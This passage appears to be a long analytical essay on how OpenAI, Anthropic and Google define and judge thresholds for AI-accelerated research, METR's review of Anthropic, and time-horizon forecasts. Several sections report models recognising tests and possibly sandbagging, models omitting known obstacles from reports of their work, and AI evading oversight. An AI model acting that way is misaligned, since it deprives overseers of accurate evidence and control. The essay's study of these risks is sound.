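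OpenAI's Critical level is further off than either, since it requires the pace of progress to increase by a factor of five. If the pace doubled every six months, it would reach Anthropic's factor of two after six months and OpenAI's factor of five after about fourteen months, counting from the same baseline.

Speed is difficult to use as a unit because someone has to choose the baseline and work out how much of the increase is due to AI. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them, over at least three generations of models. If AI was already helping during one of those generations, the baseline is too high and the threshold too hard to reach.

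The speed of progress can also be seen only in hindsight, since researchers have already done the work by the time a new model's scores show it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, considers this a good reason for Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on future models. Google's acceleration level doesn't count expected progress, because a model qualifies only once it "has been used" to speed up development.

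*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) argues that a fivefold acceleration over several months might fall within the error of current measurements, which would make the threshold almost impossible to disprove. It suggests that OpenAI commit to METR's 50% time horizon as the measure, if a fivefold acceleration in its growth is what OpenAI means. The threshold would then be testable but not necessarily reliable, because METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers almost four doublings, so a few months of data could show a fivefold acceleration or none at all. The essay also criticises OpenAI's other indicator, the superhuman research-scientist agent, because OpenAI names no test for one.

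### An intern and a researcher

OpenAI also has two goals that sound like thresholds. In autumn 2025 it set out to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that the intern can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

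The two goals therefore differ in more than task length. A person gives the intern a clear problem, then checks the result. The researcher would have to break a broad aim into smaller problems and notice when one of them was not worth solving. OpenAI's September data show a wide gap between the two, with its agents contributing to coding and experiments but rarely to high-level planning.

A company gets good publicity from reaching a goal early, and a few impressive successes may be enough to claim it. But reaching a safety threshold early brings costs and delays, so the company would prefer to see strong proof first. A sensible threshold instead requires the company to show that its model lacks the ability. OpenAI applied this standard to cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical abilities. Under this standard, a handful of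 successes should count against the company, because they make the ability hard to rule out.

Reaching a goal also has no set consequence. OpenAI's announcement that it had an intern did not in itself oblige it to do anything. Nor can anyone tell from the wording whether a company with a working intern has also given its researchers the equivalent of a mid-career engineer. Forecasters' milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's automated coder, have no set consequence either, and only need to be clear enough for people to agree afterwards on when they were reached.

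### What a threshold has to settle

Two honest evaluators with the same data should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. That requires wording that specifies nine things. OpenAI's definition of its High level for self-improvement specifies two and part of a third.

| Item | What OpenAI's High level settles |
|---|---|
| Reference person | Partly: a "mid-career" engineer, with no range of years |
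| Tasks | Open |
| Context supplied | Open: the engineer might be new to the project or know it well |
| Success rate | Open |
| Human help | Open: an assistant has a supervisor, but how much supervision counts? |
| Cost limit | Open |
| Baseline year | 2024 |
| Evidence required | Open: no test or score |
| Consequence | High-standard security controls |

Each of the open items can change whether agents meet the threshold. OpenAI's November report gives a success rate of 35% for agents working without help on research tasks of four to eight hours. If help were allowed, the rate might be twice as high. Agents that fail a threshold of 50% without help could therefore pass it with help.

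A completed version could look like this. It is an illustration, not OpenAI's wording, and all the numbers in it are open to argument.

> OpenAI will treat an AI system as High unless a test shows, with 95% confidence, that the system succeeds at fewer than 80% of the engineering tasks in OpenAI's research. An outside evaluator will draw 200 tasks at random from all such work in the previous quarter, whether people or agents did it. Each must be one that an engineer with five to ten years' experience, and six months on the project, would finish in one to five working days with the tools available in 2024. The system will have the same code, documents and messages as that engineer. Researchers may explain what they want but may not correct the work. People who know the project will judge the results without knowing who produced them. The system may cost up to five times as much as the engineer,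 including failed attempts and review. If the system is High, OpenAI will use it only for testing until the High security controls are in place, and will publish the result within 30 days.

Drawing tasks from all of the researchers' work, including what they kept for themselves, avoids testing only the tasks they delegate. The rule on help distinguishes clarifications from corrections. The cost limit, borrowed from Anthropic, is generous because a system that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year.

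The burden of proof also gives OpenAI a reason to test thoroughly. With 200 tasks, it could rule out the High level only if the system succeeded at about 75% of them or fewer. With 50 tasks, the system would have to succeed at about 68% or fewer, because chance affects the results of a smaller sample more.

A large developer could afford such a test. If the tasks averaged two and a half days and OpenAI timed an engineer on every one, the work would take 4,000 hours and cost $600,000 at the $150 an hour METR uses. The company would not have to time people again for each new model.

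Unlike OpenAI's original wording, the rewrite would not cover a system that made researchers much more productive in ways no engineer could, for instance by running hundreds of small experiments overnight. To keep the original meaning, OpenAI would have to add a second test that measured uplift across its research staff.

The nine items also leave out who makes the decision. A critique of Google's policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The essay on OpenAI's red line calls independent evaluation the central fix. Anthropic goes some way towards this by requiring an outside review of its risk report if its models have crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether its models have crossed the threshold.

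### A warning or the danger itself

A company can set its threshold at the level of ability it considers dangerous, or at a lower level that gives it time to prepare. How much lower depends on how fast the models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose a company considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous, horizons double every four months, and the safeguards take a year to build. Horizons would double three times in that year, so the company has to set its threshold at 5 hours. If it tests its models only every six months, it may learn up to six months late that a model has crossed the threshold, so the threshold has to be below 2 hours.

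Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind. It called for tests that would detect a dangerous ability before a sixfold increase in the computing power and efficiency behind a model could produce it. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the margin should be.

Google uses "alert thresholds", which it sets "marginally earlier" than the dangerous levels. They are meant to catch a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment, so they needn't allow enough time to build new safeguards. Google may set them earlier if progress speeds up, or closer to the dangerous level if a model sets off the alert but still seems far from danger. Both changes are reasonable, but a company under commercial pressure will find the second easier to justify. Google doesn't rely entirely on the alert, since Google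 DeepMind (2025) reports applying some safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level.

In April 2026 Google also added a lower level for models that are good enough at noticing their circumstances and avoiding oversight that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. This danger is separate from the danger of faster research, and a model could reach this level without speeding up research.

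The argument against early warnings is that they produce false alarms. Anthropic's autonomy threshold would have triggered stronger safeguards for models that Anthropic later judged did not need them. If that happens often, staff stop taking the alarm seriously. A threshold set at the point where a model becomes dangerous avoids this, but the safeguards then have to be ready when a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI in roughly that position. Preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks made it more urgent for the company to strengthen its monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

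The most practical design would have two levels with separate consequences. A quick automatic test would identify the warning level, and a slower expert judgement would identify the dangerous one. Anthropic had a similar design in 2025, with a lower level for automating entry-level work and an upper level for accelerating research. Its current policy has only the upper level for research, though it says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" may be sensible.

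### The risk of a precise number

Once a company announces a number, people may start working towards it. If the number is a goal, they may train models on tasks like those in the test. The score then rises faster than the model's ability, and the company claims too early that it has built its AI intern. If the number is a safety threshold, the same training would make the model cross it too soon. This does less harm, but the company could then dismiss the test as contaminated and be left without a threshold.

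For a safety threshold, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. A team that doesn't want to stop can give the model poor tools or a small budget, or treat a result just below the threshold as permission to continue. Scores can also be too low without anyone cheating. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small. It also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that by the time they do much of a company's research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety.

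In 2024, Anthropic dropped tests fixed in advance and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. This change makes a threshold harder to game but prevents outsiders from checking it, and the company both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

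A developer can have some of both by publishing the method and the pass mark while keeping the tasks secret. Tasks drawn from last quarter's work, as in the illustration, are hard to train for because they did not exist when the developer wrote the threshold. The developer could also add a clause under which strong evidence of danger triggers the same safeguards whatever the score, so that a low score alone is never enough to justify continuing.

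## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

A model that can't fix simple bugs can't do a mid-career engineer's job, but one that fixes every simple bug may or may not be able to do it. Developers have mostly relied on failures on easy tests to show that a model falls short of a threshold. By 2026 their best models were passing many of those tests, so the developers had to look for other evidence.

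### What a failed test proves

OpenAI listed four tests of AI self-improvement in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2. In OpenAI PRs, a model tries to reproduce code changes made by the company's staff. In OPQA, it tries to diagnose problems that delayed OpenAI's own projects. MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and the fourth test is PaperBench. Each test is a proxy for the ability OpenAI wants to measure.

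Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model meets a threshold. A model that meets it would pass a proxy test 99% of the time, and one that falls short would pass 60% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it meets the threshold drops to 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 15%. As models improve, more of those below the threshold pass too. Once 95% of them do, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%, and the test is no longer useful.

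A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model did its best. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises a test could deliberately fail it, which researchers call sandbagging. Good results need similar caution. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, in its tests of the model's behaviour, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

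Failing a proxy rules out a threshold only if the threshold requires the ability that the proxy measures. A model that can't write code to run finished models can't replace a whole research team, but it might still double the team's speed by doing other work. Failing that proxy would therefore rule out a threshold based on replacing people, but not one based on the pace of progress.

### When models pass the easy tests

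wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, passes on the complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation and provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that the model's heaviest users felt about twice as productive with it, and their average estimate was more than threefold. One participant in the thread simply didn't believe the figures. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, whom AI had slowed down, believed it had made them about 20% faster.

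Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and thought the answers were little evidence of the overall level of risk. The sample size matters most when everyone gives the reassuring answer. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think so.

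METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could automate research fully. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report and the review apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that already existed when the review appeared.

Evaluators can assess the company instead of each model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a project in which METR had enough access to put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. At least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, METR thinks repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising than assessing a single model when it is released. The same reasoning applies to research, which a company can speed up with a model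 it never releases.

### OpenAI's intern

In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Most of its published evidence showed how much its researchers used agents. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was spending over $600 a day on them at list prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

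OpenAI also reported that each active contributor was shipping several times as much code as before 2025, and that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI cautioned that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and researchers also gained computing power for experiments as they adopted agents.

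The Free Press Journal also mentions that researchers were posting fewer questions to an internal help channel, and that one team had closed its support sessions staffed by people. This is better evidence than the amount of code or spending, because researchers with a broken experiment would probably keep asking colleagues if agents could not help them. But it is evidence only about troubleshooting, whereas the goal was a system that could do whole research tasks.

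The evidence on long tasks is weaker, because people intervened in over half of the successful ones. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction but sets no limit on how much. If a researcher spent three hours correcting an agent on a task that would have taken her eight, the agent could still count as an intern. The announcement is therefore hard to refute, and is little evidence of what the agents could do without human help.

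### Preferring the model to an engineer

In November OpenAI had more direct evidence about its High threshold, which compares a model's help with that of a mid-career research engineer working as an assistant. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Including the 2024 model matches the threshold's 2024 baseline, when researchers already had some help from AI.

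On 18 November, the day it published its report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold and that Astra was its first externally deployed model to do so. This leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier. The High rating is more credible than the intern announcement in one respect, because it commits OpenAI to costly safeguards.

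Such a lopsided vote is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 28 were a random sample, at least 82% of all the researchers would probably agree with them. But the sample may not have been random, since people who like working with agents are more likely to answer a poll about them.

The researchers may also have been comparing one person with a team of agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while an engineer would cost $1,200 a day at the $150 an hour that METR uses. The heaviest tenth of users each used $23,000 worth or more a day, enough to pay about 19 engineers. A preference for agents could therefore reflect their number and speed instead of the ability of any one agent. This matters less for OpenAI's threshold, which concerns the model's effect on researchers, than it would for a claim that the model can do an engineer's job.

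The answer probably also depends on the time period. A new engineer takes up a colleague's time while learning the project, so almost anyone would choose the agents for the next week. Over two years, the engineer might be the better choice if the agents still needed someone to check their work.

A different survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 101 respondents. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. This question is harder to answer carelessly than one about productivity, because respondents have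 to say what they would give up, but none of them actually had to give it up.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People may remember their own contributions best, so these accounts could understate the agents' share.

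None of this suggests that OpenAI is near its Critical level, which requires progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is only 17% higher, and the two periods overlap.

### Anthropic's changing estimates

Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", according to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours. Its later estimates came closer to the threshold, at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

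In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, and those models could be wrong about how much they contributed.

A share like this can also rise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose researchers complete 100 pieces of work a month, and Claude leads one of them. Then they start giving Claude small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and Claude leads 34 more pieces. Its share rises to 35 out of 134, or 26%, although people still lead the same 99 pieces. The extra experiments might have great value or almost none, and readers couldn't tell which from the index alone.

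Anthropic had invited METR to examine the same question from inside the company. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They saw the scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, team surveys and internal analyses, and they conducted about 15 interviews. METR published the results on 5 November.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the result quoted by thezvi, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

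The estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anyone judging whether the threshold had been crossed from released models alone would have seen a slower trend.

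Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it used Anthropic's private numbers. That is also less than a factor of 2, and some of the models behind it did not exist when Anthropic wrote its August report. But METR had read both the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

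Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this number very uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would have been 1.2, so the actual pace would be about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automated research plausibly causes a substantial part of the increase, so even a share well below 80% would be enough.

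METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. The timing fits AI as a cause, since progress sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this evidence.

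Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

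Both figures could be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the steps in a project 12 times as fast and left the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, unchanged, the project would go only twice as fast. But people also seem to exaggerate. If AI really made a team 12 times as productive, the team could give up 92% of its members, keep the agents, and get as much done, but researchers at OpenAI, admittedly a different company, were willing to give up only 40%.

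### Arguments over the trend

The strongest objection Rodriguez found is Toby Ord's: Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord estimates that, without this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, if an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year, subtracting a one-off jump of 5 points would leave 14 points of ordinary progress, or 1.4 times the earlier rate.

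This is compatible with METR's finding about computing power. A company's computing power can grow steadily over several years while the amount used to train its models rises in jumps, because it trains a very large model only occasionally. A trend line that begins shortly before one of these jumps will be too steep.

thezvi thinks the unreleased models refute this reading, since a jump followed by progress at the old rate does not fit their scores. They do count against it, but Anthropic trained all three within a few months, too short a period to establish a new rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes a different reply. He points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may be true, but it asks readers to accept evidence that they can't see.

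METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and fewer models, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against its competitors' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a company can learn from what others have already done. OpenAI's 17% acceleration gives some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. If that is right, much of what looks like AI speeding up research would be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

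Revenue growth is another possible explanation. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which allows more experiments and larger training runs. METR's finding about training compute does not by itself rule out a contribution from the experiments, though METR also had figures on experiments.

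Todd's numbers also show how a total's growth rate can rise while the growth rate of each part stays constant. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. An index that combines many kinds of task could accelerate in the same way if the tasks on which models improve fastest came to count for more.

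METR's result applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also thinks the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make the recent one look better. Naam uses little Anthropic data in his comparison of benchmarks with real research, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR notes that scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

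### A result that straddles the line

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold of 2. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Anthropic would therefore have to act if it were required to show that it had not crossed the threshold, but not if action required proof that it had.

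Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, judging from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic did not say so at first. Co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

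According to Rodriguez, Anthropic told investors later in November, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it had crossed the threshold. It cited the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models, and added only that it was evaluating the implications. Cotra and Anthropic therefore came to agree that the threshold had been crossed, but Ord's objection still matters for how far past it the company is. If progress were 1.4 times the old rate, the case for a crossing would rest mainly on models that Anthropic had yet to finish.

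### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, because any competitor could use a detailed account of what works, but a company could also use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research.

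Even with full access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more. It also relied on Anthropic for the data and much of the explanation, since two Anthropic specialists met frequently with METR's staff and did some of the analysis. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts access to their models.

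### Weighing different kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence tends to mislead in its own way, and some of the errors would be fairly cheap to check.

| Evidence | Likely error | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | Passing looks like meeting the threshold, and a model that holds back looks weak | Use new tasks drawn from recent work, and look for signs of deliberate failure |
| Polls of what staff prefer | Enthusiasts answer, and convenience counts as ability | Poll a random sample, with a fixed budget and period |
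| Self-reported productivity | Estimates are too high | Time the same people with and without AI |
| Counts of code, experiments or spending | Volume looks like progress | Count how much of the work reached a finished model |
| Trends in test scores | A single jump or catching up looks like acceleration | Add later models, and compare them with competitors' |
| Outside investigation | The company controls the data and what the public sees | Give a second team the same records |

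Agreement between two kinds of evidence is reassuring only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Staff polls and interviews draw on the same people, who may all have been impressed by the same new model. An agent's account of its own work can also affect several measures at once. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A researcher who believed such a report would overestimate her productivity, and an automatic classifier applied to the same session might count it as a success.

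The test scores and the staff's impressions are more independent of each other, so their agreement is some evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic. But their estimates of its size differ widely, and most of the evidence METR used to choose between them is redacted. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone other than Anthropic and METR read the full report without giving it to competitors.

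## Forecasting when a threshold will be reached

Anthropic's statement to investors that it had crossed its research threshold was partly a forecast, because it relied partly on models the company had yet to finish. Forecasts of AI ability measured against human work often start from METR's time horizons, because the record goes back to models from 2019. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called these time horizons the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the AI 2027 scenario.

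To make a forecast, count how many times the present horizon has to double to reach the required one, then multiply by the time each doubling takes:

months = d × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

where d is the doubling time in months. Going from 4 hours to 32, for example, takes three doublings, or a year if each takes four months.

### Seven months, four months and 3.6

METR's data have produced three widely used doubling times.

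| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Data |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | 3.3-fold | Leading models from 2019 to early 2025, original task collection |
| About 4 months | 7-fold | Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | November 2026 update, with longer and more open-ended tasks |

The seven-month figure describes what METR calls a smooth trend over six years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the four-month figure more exactly as 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158 days. The 3.6-month figure comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

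METR's first paper noted that growth in horizons might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Results from later models confirmed the speedup. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, a doubling every 3.5 months.

A forecast from the same month shows how much the choice of trend matters. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, which the long-run trend would raise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central guess to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too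 low. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, the outcome was near the top of her range. A doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's release would have predicted it almost exactly.

The fast trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies could increase that share very quickly while it was small. Raising it from 2% to 50% of a fixed budget multiplies spending on reinforcement learning by 25, but after that the spending can at most double. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

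Part of the speed-up could also be measurement error. Kwa argues that mistakes in the human times of long tasks hardly affect the long-run trend, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. His colleague Tom Cunningham replied that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could still misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, they would add one false doubling. That would matter little over 13 doublings, but it would account for a third of the growth in a year when horizons appear to double three times.

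### From a working week to a working year

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a threshold requires 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach the threshold in about 20 months, or mid-2028 counting from November 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it would take 40 months, until early 2030.

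The required horizon matters as much as the doubling time.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 years) | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

Two people who agree on the faster trend can give dates three years apart because one has a month-long task in mind and the other a project of 100 person-years. But if the present horizon were really 20 hours or 80, the date would move by only one doubling time.

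The row for 20,000 hours also applies to a forecaster who requires ten times the horizon to allow for missing context. A factor of ten is about the middle of METR's range for contractors compared with maintainers. It adds 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one. This allowance is probably too high for a job that lasts a year, but it could also cover other ways real work is messier than a test.

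Requiring higher reliability also delays the date. For a model whose curve has a slope of 0.6, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or another 8 to 16 months.

The starting point could also be much lower than 40 hours. The success rates that OpenAI reports for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.8 doublings, or about four years. The 80% horizon barely grew between March and October, and at that pace it would take about 25 years to reach 2,000 hours. Two measurements are too few to support a 25-year extrapolation, but they show why Naam distrusts forecasts based on METR's chart.

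### The horizon an automated coder needs

Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. An AI company has one if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To forecast a date, they have to decide what time horizon such a system would have.

Their group's estimates have varied widely. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, considered a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, which also has to be much faster and cheaper than the best engineer. Jurkovic thought it required an 80% horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought ten years. Lifland put the requirement at six months of real work by the best people with strong incentives, and converted it to ten years on METR's tasks with METR's baseliners, a 20-fold allowance for the difference between tests and real work. They assumed that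 the horizon, then 15 minutes, would double every 4.5 months, which would take it to Jurkovic's requirement in 45 months and Lifland's in 73.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He reasoned, in effect, that if a model with a horizon of hours was already that useful, an automated coder would not need a three-year horizon. He also shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At the new rate, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Together with newer data, these two changes moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

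It makes sense to revise the required horizon after seeing what a model with a known horizon can do, but the forecast then depends partly on how impressed the forecaster is. Opus 4.6 had influenced both the required horizon and the doubling time.

By August the group was unsure which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, and preferred uplift. Their method extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If engineers go from working 1.5 times as fast with AI to working 3 times as fast, uplift minus 1 doubles twice, from 0.5 to 2. Uplift is closer than task length to what the milestone is about, but someone still has to choose the required value, and measurements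 of uplift are unreliable.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

The calculation so far assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, where d is the length of the first. In the version of growth that speeds up, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling 10% shorter, so r was 0.9. Starting from 40 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, small changes in r have large effects.

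| Each doubling takes | Reaches 2,000 hours | Reaches 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 26 months | 80 months |
| As long as the last | 20 months | 44 months |
| 10% less | 16 months | 26 months |
| 20% less | 13 months | 17 months |

When r is below 1, the total time has a limit, d / (1 − r), at which the horizon becomes infinite. In the last row this happens after 18 months. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for an infinite horizon. An artificial general intelligence should be able to carry out a project of any length, and steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so the doublings would have to come faster eventually.

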